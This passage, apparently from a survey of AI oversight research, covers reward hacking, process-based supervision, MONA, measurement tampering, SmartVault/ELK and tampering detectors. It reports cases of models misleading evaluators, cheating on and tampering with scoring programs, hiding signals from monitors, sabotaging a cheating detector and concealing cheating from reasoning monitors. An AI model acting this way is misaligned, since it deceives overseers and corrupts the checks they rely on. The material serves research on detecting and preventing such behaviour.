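| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
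|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. After training, the first model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The second wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write. One program failed almost three-quarters of the full set of tests but passed every test its evaluator tried. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being careless.

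When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. They also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these programs it was hardly better than guessing.

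The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. Experts with a whole day might have caught most of the mistakes. But an overseer who lacks the knowledge behind a decision is in a worse position than these evaluators, who could have found the right answer by reading the passage carefully.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

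Newer models work on long tasks, often with an automatic check at the end instead of a human rater, and they sometimes pass the check by cheating. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has caught models doing this in its own evaluations. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 but cheats on 20 of those. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success and 40 per cent if it counts as failure. An overseer can't work out the lower figure just from knowing which runs passed. Somebody has to look at how the model got its results. Systems can also interfere directly with the sensors or programs that score them.

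### Scoring the steps

If measured results are easy to game, the overseer could use process-based evaluation, which scores the steps or reasons that lead to a decision without waiting for its results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They wanted developers to build AI systems from steps that people understand and to supervise each step. They pointed out that this also works where good measurements of results don't exist, as in long-range forecasting and policy. They thought it would, in the long run, help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game their measures, and they feared that developers would find it hard to switch once outcome-based systems were established.

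Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using school mathematics problems. They trained a model with 70 billion weights either to reach the right final answer, by whatever steps, or to imitate solutions that people had written. They counted wrong final answers, and also faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right. In the last two rows, they used a reward model trained on final answers to choose the best of 96 attempts.

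| What the model learned from | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, with a reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions, with a reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two approaches were about equally accurate. Training on final answers needed much less human writing, but it produced more right answers with faulty reasoning. In one example, the model had to say how many face masks someone uses every two days. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer. The counts of faulty steps are rough, since raters often disagreed about what was a mistake.

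Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more often with people's verdicts on individual steps (85 per cent) than with the final-answer labels (77 per cent). Recognising a sound step may be easier for a reward model than working out the whole answer. The finding suggests that training on outcomes can sometimes teach good reasoning, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same in other fields, since manipulating a customer, for example, may well raise the customer's satisfaction score.

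### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Scoring each step isn't enough if training also rewards a step for what happens afterwards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose each action for the total of its present and future rewards:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A system trained this way can learn to take a step that looks harmless because that step makes a later reward easier to get.

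Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training credits each action only with

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that pays off three steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

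In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, which used the same scores, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The set-up is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model at the start to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

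The second experiment used invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether their cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model first had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised it if it did. It then had to accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone.

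With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when an English teacher had identical figures, it called the money left over after expenses extremely low. The monitor detected almost none of this, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

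The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden signal. The penalty therefore didn't make the model hide nationality, and the researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss it before this training.

In a third, much simpler experiment, a simulated agent pushed blocks around a grid and could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. MONA prevented this too. When the researchers made the agent optimise more steps ahead, it was more likely to block the camera, but it also did its job better when the overseer's forecasts were poor.

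MONA stops working if real results influence the overseer's approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with the score of the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The trained model learned to steer this copy with the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the loan decisions again. An overseer who keeps giving more approval to whatever has recently worked might slowly bring back the same problem.

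### Steps that nobody can judge

MONA limits a system to plans whose value the overseer can foresee, which rules out some good ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the second game of Go that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no overseer would have forecast its value. Learning from results is safe in Go because winning is the actual goal. Where the measure of success may be wrong, a baffling move could be either a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer often can't tell which.

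MONA restricts a system less than training it to imitate an expert would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, because they think monitoring and correcting bad behaviour is usually enough. They propose it for systems whose bad behaviour people could no longer detect.

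The method also does not prevent a trick that fits within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that checks for the expected tests and returns the listed answers. The system can also get a step approved by being persuasive, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, since it still gains from misleading the person who approves the step. Developers have to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may be a severe constraint for a system far more capable than people.

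A more basic objection is that process-based evaluation requires the overseer to understand the AI's work, and the overseer turned to judging results because they lacked that understanding. Uesato and colleagues accept that process-based evaluation can compete in general only if people come to understand more, perhaps with the help of methods such as debate. For Christiano's accelerator, the physicists would have to judge whether each part of the design is likely to help, but they can't follow the physics. If they withhold approval, training steers the system away from such designs. That is safer than building the machine without understanding it, but it amounts to refusing every design of this kind in advance and giving up any benefits.

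Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could get forecasts from a better-informed source, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The system could then learn any plan whose value these forecasters can see. But in the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary, correctly expect the decision to score well and bid up its price. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. If the forecaster is itself a trained model, the overseer must also decide whether to believe its forecasts, and may have only its past accuracy as evidence.

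## Measurements that the system can corrupt

Engineers measuring a new chip's power consumption can trust their meter to read the power correctly, even if power is the wrong thing to measure. An overseer loses that assurance if the system can affect the meter. Measurement tampering means interfering with the process that produces a measurement so that it shows a good result whatever has happened. The instrument then no longer tracks the quantity it is supposed to measure, whereas in proxy gaming the instrument works but the overseer has picked the wrong quantity.

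An overseer who discovers that a system is gaming a measurement can measure something closer to what they want, perhaps with the same instruments. This doesn't help against tampering, because a system that controls the reading can make any quantity look good.

A student who learns only the topics that will be in an exam is gaming the exam, but the mark still correctly reflects how well they know those topics. A student who breaks into the school's records and changes the mark is tampering, because the mark no longer depends on their answers.

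Cheating on an emissions test is harder to classify as gaming or tampering. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and fully applied the pollution controls only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This seems to be gaming, because the laboratory's instruments correctly measured the exhaust, and researchers had exposed the discrepancy by using similar instruments on the road. But the test was supposed to sample normal driving, and someone who counts the sampling as part of the measurement could call this tampering. Volkswagen's software was designed to deceive but didn't interfere with the instruments, so deception is a poor way to distinguish tampering from gaming.

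A program that edits its own tests so that they always pass is clearly tampering with them, because they would pass even if the program did nothing useful. If it instead recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect, it is gaming them, because the tests still correctly record what it returned.

The answer can also depend on what counts as the instrument. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that puts a picture in front of its camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define this kind of tampering by the link between the observation and the facts that matter for the task, and allow for harmless changes, such as a robot turning its head. By their definition, replacing the SmartVault's diamond with a glass copy is tampering even though the camera still works. They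 regard such cases as a special kind of gaming.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that whether a system is gaming a rule or tampering with evidence can depend on how developers state the reward. A system that fakes the appearance of a diamond in a vault is gaming the rule if developers promised a point when a diamond appears to be there, but tampering with the evidence if they promised a point when one really is there. The paper reserves the term "measurement tampering" for cases with several measurements, reliable enough that they wouldn't all fail together by chance.

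### Why the SmartVault would fool its camera

The SmartVault's planner picks the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan might stop the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the two videos look the same, the plans get the same score.

Suppose one plan in a million protects the diamond from a skilled thief, while one in twenty fools the camera. A planner that chooses at random among the plans with perfect videos is then 50,000 times as likely to choose one that fools the camera. If the thief is clumsy and the vault can stop him by closing a door, plans that protect the diamond might be far more common. The danger grows as the real task becomes harder relative to faking it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if corrupting sensors is easier than achieving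 people's goals, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt the sensors.

The planner only compares scores, so it can choose a plan that deceives the owner without representing the owner as someone to fool. A more accurate predictor wouldn't solve the problem, because it would correctly predict that the photograph will look like a diamond.

### Changing the reward or changing what it is based on

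Everitt and his co-authors use causal diagrams to work out when a system can gain by tampering. They draw arrows from each action to whatever it can affect, and from there to the reward. A system can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing can affect another, not that it will.

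In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the state of the world, which affects its reward. Developers want the system to influence its reward this way. But if the system can reach the program that calculates its reward, called the reward function, it can also influence the reward by changing that program.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that moves around a grid and is meant to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. By mistake, its reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent passes, but the agent can also step on switches that change the reward for each object. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly uses the switches to make both rewards positive and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

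One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to score every possible future with its current reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time and $R$ the resulting reward. At time $k$, the agent's aim changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

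Future reward functions don't appear in the second sum, so the agent gains nothing directly by making them more generous. It may still have a reason to protect its current reward function, because a different one would change its later actions. If it takes this into account, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present aim will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. This result also assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

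The SmartVault already has this protection. Christiano and colleagues note that its planner uses what Everitt and his co-authors call current-RF (reward function) optimisation. It scores predicted videos with the current model of the owner's judgment, so replacing that model with a more lenient one would not raise a plan's score. But an action can still raise the score by changing what the camera shows, because the current model gives a convincing fake a high score.

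In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its view with pictures of diamonds and get the maximum reward without moving a real diamond. An agent that also navigates by the camera has some incentive not to do this, because it would lose useful information. That incentive is missing in the simplified SmartVault, which commits to all its actions before it sees any results.

Everitt and his co-authors discuss two ways to remove this incentive. Developers could base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, and withhold it whenever the actions include tampering. They would then have to recognise tampering from the actions, which the vault's owner can't do. They could instead base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, so that a photograph earns nothing if the agent believes the diamond is gone. This works only if the reward function interprets those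 beliefs correctly. A model trained to predict observations may also not learn to track the diamond unless some later observation could reveal whether it is there.

Developers could also try to isolate or encrypt the whole reward process. Everitt and his co-authors don't expect this to keep working as systems become more capable, because a capable enough system may get around most defences.

### Adding more sensors

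The owner could install more cameras, add a scale under the pedestal and have the sensors watch each other. Suppose the vault has three sensors, and 5 per cent of plans fool any given one. If the failures are independent, the share of plans that fool all three is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125 per cent. But if every plan that fools one sensor fools the others too, for example by corrupting the computer that collects their readings, the share is still 5 per cent.

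The next table shows how this affects the planner's choice, again assuming that one plan in a million really protects the diamond. In the last column, a tenth of the plans that fool a given sensor use a weak point shared by all the sensors, and the other failures are independent.

| Number of sensors | Fooling plans for each genuine one, if failures are independent | Fooling plans for each genuine one, with a common weak point |
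|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 125 | about 5,100 |
| 5 | 0.3 | about 5,000 |
| 10 | almost none | about 5,000 |

With five independent sensors, a planner that chooses at random among the plans that look good picks one that is actually good about three times in four, and with ten it almost always does. If the sensors share a weak point, adding more beyond the first few makes almost no difference.

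Independence is also hard to establish by testing. An owner might try a thousand random plans and find none that fools all the sensors, but the planner could still find one because it searches far more plans and selects those with high scores.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors but give two reasons not to rely on them. A sophisticated system carrying out a complex plan may defeat the sensors, and whether it can depends on facts that nobody can know in advance, so this defence does not meet their worst-case standard. They also think it would be unnecessarily dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it, and they would rather avoid building systems that search for ways to fool people.

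The first reason matters less to an owner who will accept a small risk, for whom five good sensors may be much better than one. The second reason applies even while the defence is working, because each improvement to the planner could require better sensors, and the owner may not know when the current ones are no longer good enough.

A person who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor. Christiano and his co-authors worry most about the extreme case in which the AI, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitors and writes the report itself.

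The owner could also hold back some sensors, so that the predictor isn't trained to forecast their readings. People would check these extra sensors when labelling examples, hoping to notice tampering that the others miss. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that a model trained on those labels could learn to predict all the readings, including the hidden ones, and answer as a person who saw them would. The AI may also be able to deduce that the extra sensors exist.

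### Trying to detect tampering

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research looked for signs of tampering inside language models that predict measurements. They built four datasets, each with several measurements of one outcome.

| Dataset | The case | The measurements | The ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber change a list of objects | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond | Whether the diamond is still in the list |
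| Generated stories | An AI in a story describes its plan to make a certain profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Whether the account holds the money |
| Text properties | A model rewrites a text by following a list of conditional instructions | Whether the new text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Whether the original text met the last condition |
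| Function correctness | A short piece of code comes with a description of its task | Whether the code passes each of five to ten tests | Whether the code is correct |

The researchers deliberately included examples in which the measurements were misleading, and no AI tampered with anything to produce them. In one vault program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has already altered the other two measurements. For the stories, GPT-4 wrote the plans and judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

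Each dataset has trusted and untrusted cases. Trusted cases are simple enough for people to understand, and their measurements always match the truth. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted cases. In 40 per cent of the untrusted cases, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there (a real positive). In another 10 per cent, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone (a fake positive). The detectors had to tell real positives from fake ones without training on labelled fakes, because an overseer would have none.

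The most direct approach is to train a model on the trusted cases and hope it learns to recognise the diamond, not just good readings. Three other methods use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to tell such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where all the measurements were positive. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model to tampering that had partly failed.
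- **Dirtiness probing.** This probe learns to tell positive trusted cases from positive untrusted ones. It may pick out fakes if they look stranger to the model than real positives do.
- **Probing after concept erasure.** The researchers removed the part of the model's activity that most directly indicates whether all the measurements are positive. They then trained a probe on the trusted cases, hoping that it would use what the model represents about the diamond itself.

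A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the whole model to predict every individual measurement. It doesn't train the model on the combined verdict for untrusted cases where all the measurements are positive, so that the model isn't rewarded for treating fakes as genuine.

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For an upper bound on this score, the researchers also trained detectors on the true answers, which an overseer would not have.

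On the vault programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, so even the best method ranked about one pair in 14 in the wrong order. Roger and his co-authors write in one place that four methods come close to the ceiling and in another that none does.

The results were worse elsewhere. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell well short of the ceiling, which was almost perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing because they relied on a feature that indicated the opposite in untrusted stories. On the rewritten texts, the best method beat the simple ones but was again below the ceiling. On the code, no method clearly beat the simplest ones, partly because the models were poor at predicting which tests would pass.

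Another experiment casts doubt on the good results for the vault. The researchers replaced the programming keywords and symbols with random letters, and the detectors did almost as well as before. This suggests that the models were mostly finding patterns in the artificial data, with little help from what they had learned about code. But the detectors also worked on programs with kinds of actions they hadn't seen in training, so they had learned more than a list of tricks.

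Roger and his co-authors think tampering may be easier to detect than most other information a model holds, because failed attempts can leave evidence. If the vault tampers with only one of two cameras, the videos won't match. But the probe needs examples of such failures, and a system trained to avoid inconsistent readings may produce very few. They suggest that people could stage partial tampering to supply more. They didn't test their methods on a system trained to evade those methods.

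Tampering might also be detectable because it changes why the readings agree. Three measurements normally agree because there is a diamond, but after successful tampering they agree because something has altered each of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to find the reason for good readings in cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still applies in a new case. This could work without any examples of tampering, but it needs a way to identify reasons inside a model.

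Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later studied a closely related task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tested many ways to flag cases that a model handles differently from those in its training environment, using "quirky" models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

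Even a perfect detector would show the overseer only whether to trust the measurements. At a power station, it could detect that an AI had hacked the electricity meters, but not that the AI's maintenance plan would cause a breakdown in ten years. Roger and colleagues accept that their approach works only for concrete outcomes that people can measure soon after an action.

### Models that interfere with their scores

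The Redwood datasets imitate tampering, but newer models have interfered with real scoring programs. The US standards agency NIST calls it evaluation cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, making the measurement invalid. The term covers both gaming and tampering. NIST says such cheating is already beginning to cause problems for people who test AI agents and may become a larger threat as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

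METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring program, but in less than 1 per cent of runs on a larger set. Some of this was tampering in the strict sense, as when the model interfered with the timing in a task that required a faster program. The two sets differed in other ways too, so seeing the scoring program may not explain the whole difference. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

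A model that learns to cheat on its scores may also interfere with the tools for catching it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that was given information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then learned to use them in training. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen training tasks they knew were open to cheating, so this figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary models sabotage such programs.

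NIST recommends reading the records of what a model did, which can reveal cheating as well as more ordinary faults in a test. NIST (2025) describes a tool for its own reviews in which three AI models read each record and rate their confidence that it contains cheating from 1 to 10. The reported results count cases with an average rating of at least 5. The tool makes it practical to review many records, but the AI reviewers can recognise cheating only if the records contain evidence of it and the reviewers know enough to identify it.

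Training a model against such a reviewer can make the reviewer less useful. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the written reasoning of another that was learning to program. The second model often wrote that it planned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, so the monitor caught it easily. When the researchers added a penalty for such reasoning and trained the model for long enough, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat, and the monitor missed most of it.

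## Training a model to report what it knows

Tampering detectors look for signs that something is wrong with a measurement, but an overseer could also try asking the model. If the SmartVault's predictor correctly forecasts a video faked with a photograph, something in its computation presumably reflects the photograph. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The knowledge is latent because it affects the model's predictions without appearing in them.

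Honest answers would let the owner reject any plan that would lose the diamond, even without understanding how the plan works. The planner could search as widely as before, but plans that fool the camera would no longer score well.

Christiano and his co-authors picture the predictor as a system that first works out what will happen and then turns this into a video. They attach the reporter to the first stage so that it can use the same computation to answer questions. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault and tampers so clumsily that anyone can see it. People answer questions about these cases, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The hope is that it will then answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

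### When a model knows that its answer is wrong

To show that a training method has failed, Christiano and colleagues want a case in which the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. They set three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** Someone who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. It is less clear what to say if someone replaces its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years.
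- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

They also give fuller criteria for knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and the model should predict better because of that feature, including in the case at hand. For example, suppose one value inside the predictor is high whenever something covers the lens, and the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal if researchers force that value down. This would be good reason to say the predictor knows about the photograph. Christiano and his co-authors offer these criteria as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition.

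"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to questions that people already understand, a restriction it calls narrow elicitation. The physicists with the accelerator design might ask whether the predicted readings will come from real collisions or from a detector fault, but they wouldn't ask the model to teach them its physics. If an outcome depends on something for which people have no concept, the reporter may attribute it to chance, but it must not deny a plain fact such as the theft of the diamond.

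### Two reporters with the same answers

A reporter could pass its training in at least two ways. It could be a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own representation of the situation, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and answers with that.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state once it has worked out the effects of an action $a$, and let $v$ be the video it predicts. Let $A(q, \cdot)$ stand for the way a person answers question $q$ from a given picture of the situation. The two reporters compute

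$$\text{translator: } A\big(q,\, T(z)\big) \qquad\quad \text{simulator: } A\big(q,\, H(o, a, v)\big)$$

Here $T(z)$ is the predictor's picture translated into human concepts, and $H(o, a, v)$ is the picture a person would form from the earlier observations $o$, the action $a$ and the video $v$. If a thief steals the diamond and hides the theft from the camera with a photograph of it, $T(z)$ contains an empty pedestal and $H(o, a, v)$ contains a diamond.

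In the training cases, people can see what happened, so the two pictures agree on every question asked. Both reporters therefore give the same answers and get the same score. Adding more easy questions doesn't help, because the reporters agree on those too. They disagree only where people are mistaken, and in those cases people can't supply correct labels.

Mistaken labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1 per cent of them wrong, in ways that a good model of people could predict. The human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator gives the true answer every time and so disagrees with 100 of the labels. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the simulator.

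How much this matters depends on how strongly training also favours simple reporters. Suppose each reporter gives 99 per cent probability to its own answers, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each label. The translator's total loss is then higher by

$$100 \times (\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01) \approx 460$$

A prior that halves a reporter's probability for each extra yes-or-no choice in its description would make up for this if the translator's description were about 660 choices shorter than the simulator's, which is a very small difference for programs of this size. With a billion labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 66 million choices shorter. Random labeling errors would matter much less, because the simulator couldn't predict them either.

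Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from labelling errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better, train an AI critic to point out how the labellers might be wrong, and recheck any labels that have an unusual influence on the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside mainly because the two reporters would still score equally well with perfect labels.

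### The instrumental policy

Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2020, when he wrote that a model might learn the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer will get the lowest loss. He returned to it in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, with the example of an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger and about the talks between executives that led the AI to expect it. An AI with the intended policy would report both, while one with the instrumental policy would report them only if doing so lowered its loss.

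The human simulator follows the instrumental policy when the loss measures agreement with human answers. Switching to a different loss doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn to game that one too. The AI may also need to predict people for its main task, and it can then reuse what it learned about them to game the loss. But to report what it knows about the merger, it might have to learn a new way to put its internal representations into words.

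One commenter on the post added that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A reporter that has to match the wording a person would choose needs a good model of how that person thinks, so even training on true answers could encourage it to simulate people.

According to Christiano, many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to learn the intended policy anyway, because honest reporting might be the most natural way to answer questions correctly. He didn't claim that this was wrong, but he wanted to find the simplest case in which it would fail.

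### Trying to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues look for such cases by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. The situation must be plausible but need not be likely.

The builder might get better labels by having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer will fail to match it. But the breaker can reply with a reporter that imitates someone who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

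Giving the operator AI assistants would let the operator label more cases correctly, but the predictor may still learn things that the assistants lack the resources to discover. Imitative generalisation might find a better model for the operator to use, but an ontology mismatch could prevent the operator from finding the diamond in that model. The builder therefore turns to penalties that raise the loss of any reporter with a feature typical of a simulator.

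One option is to penalise complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the human model has a fixed size, and the dictionary can grow without obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person. If the predictor represents the world as fundamental fields, for example, the translator has to get from fields to atoms to molecules to people before it can count the people in a room.

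Penalising computation looks more promising, because a simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker replies that looking things up in a huge predictor might also be slow, and that the training questions may need only easy human inferences. Harder questions won't necessarily help, because an encrypted message, for instance, could defeat the translator as well as the simulator. Christiano and his co-authors thought that a carefully chosen set of questions might still give the translator the advantage.

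The builder could also penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later tears, the translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what people will believe.

The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first hacks the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Right after the hack, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe but still uncertain whether the robber will take it, so the simulator can now answer first.

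Another difference is that a translator works with only one predictor. It might report that the diamond is in the room whenever the 38th and 187th values in the network are equal, a rule that would produce nonsense in any other network. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor, and the builder can penalise it for that. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsensical answers if they don't match. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as it might be if it consisted of a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms.

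Lastly, the builder could compare a reporter's answers across cases. Of two nearly identical robberies, one might leave a visible trace of tampering and the other might not. It is suspicious if the reporter mentions tampering only where people could see it. But if training penalises such patterns, a simulator can learn to give consistent answers across all the cases that people compare. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that some such strategy always exists, but they called their argument very far from watertight, since the strategy might take more computation than answering truthfully.

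### Prizes for new ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Many of the proposals shared the same few ideas.

| Proposal | Why it should favour the translator | Counterexample |
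|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | A simulator can use the internal state like a dice roll, to pick one of the stories that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting people | A simulator contains a model of people | A simulator can scramble that model so that nothing else can use it |
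| Reward answers that help a second AI with another task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can encode information in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers when the situation changes only slightly | A simulator changes its answer abruptly when a fake screen goes up just too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, and adding "not" is a small change to a sentence but a large one in the world |
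| Compress the predictor's state, leaving out what would reveal the video | A simulator needs to know what people will see | The compression itself can simulate a person and keep only what that person would believe |

The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that it thought overcame every counterexample it had listed. It then looked for new counterexamples, some of which needed further pessimistic assumptions. For instance, it wasn't clear that any real program could carry out the compression in the last row. The contest therefore produced no method that works in every case, but it didn't prove that none exists.

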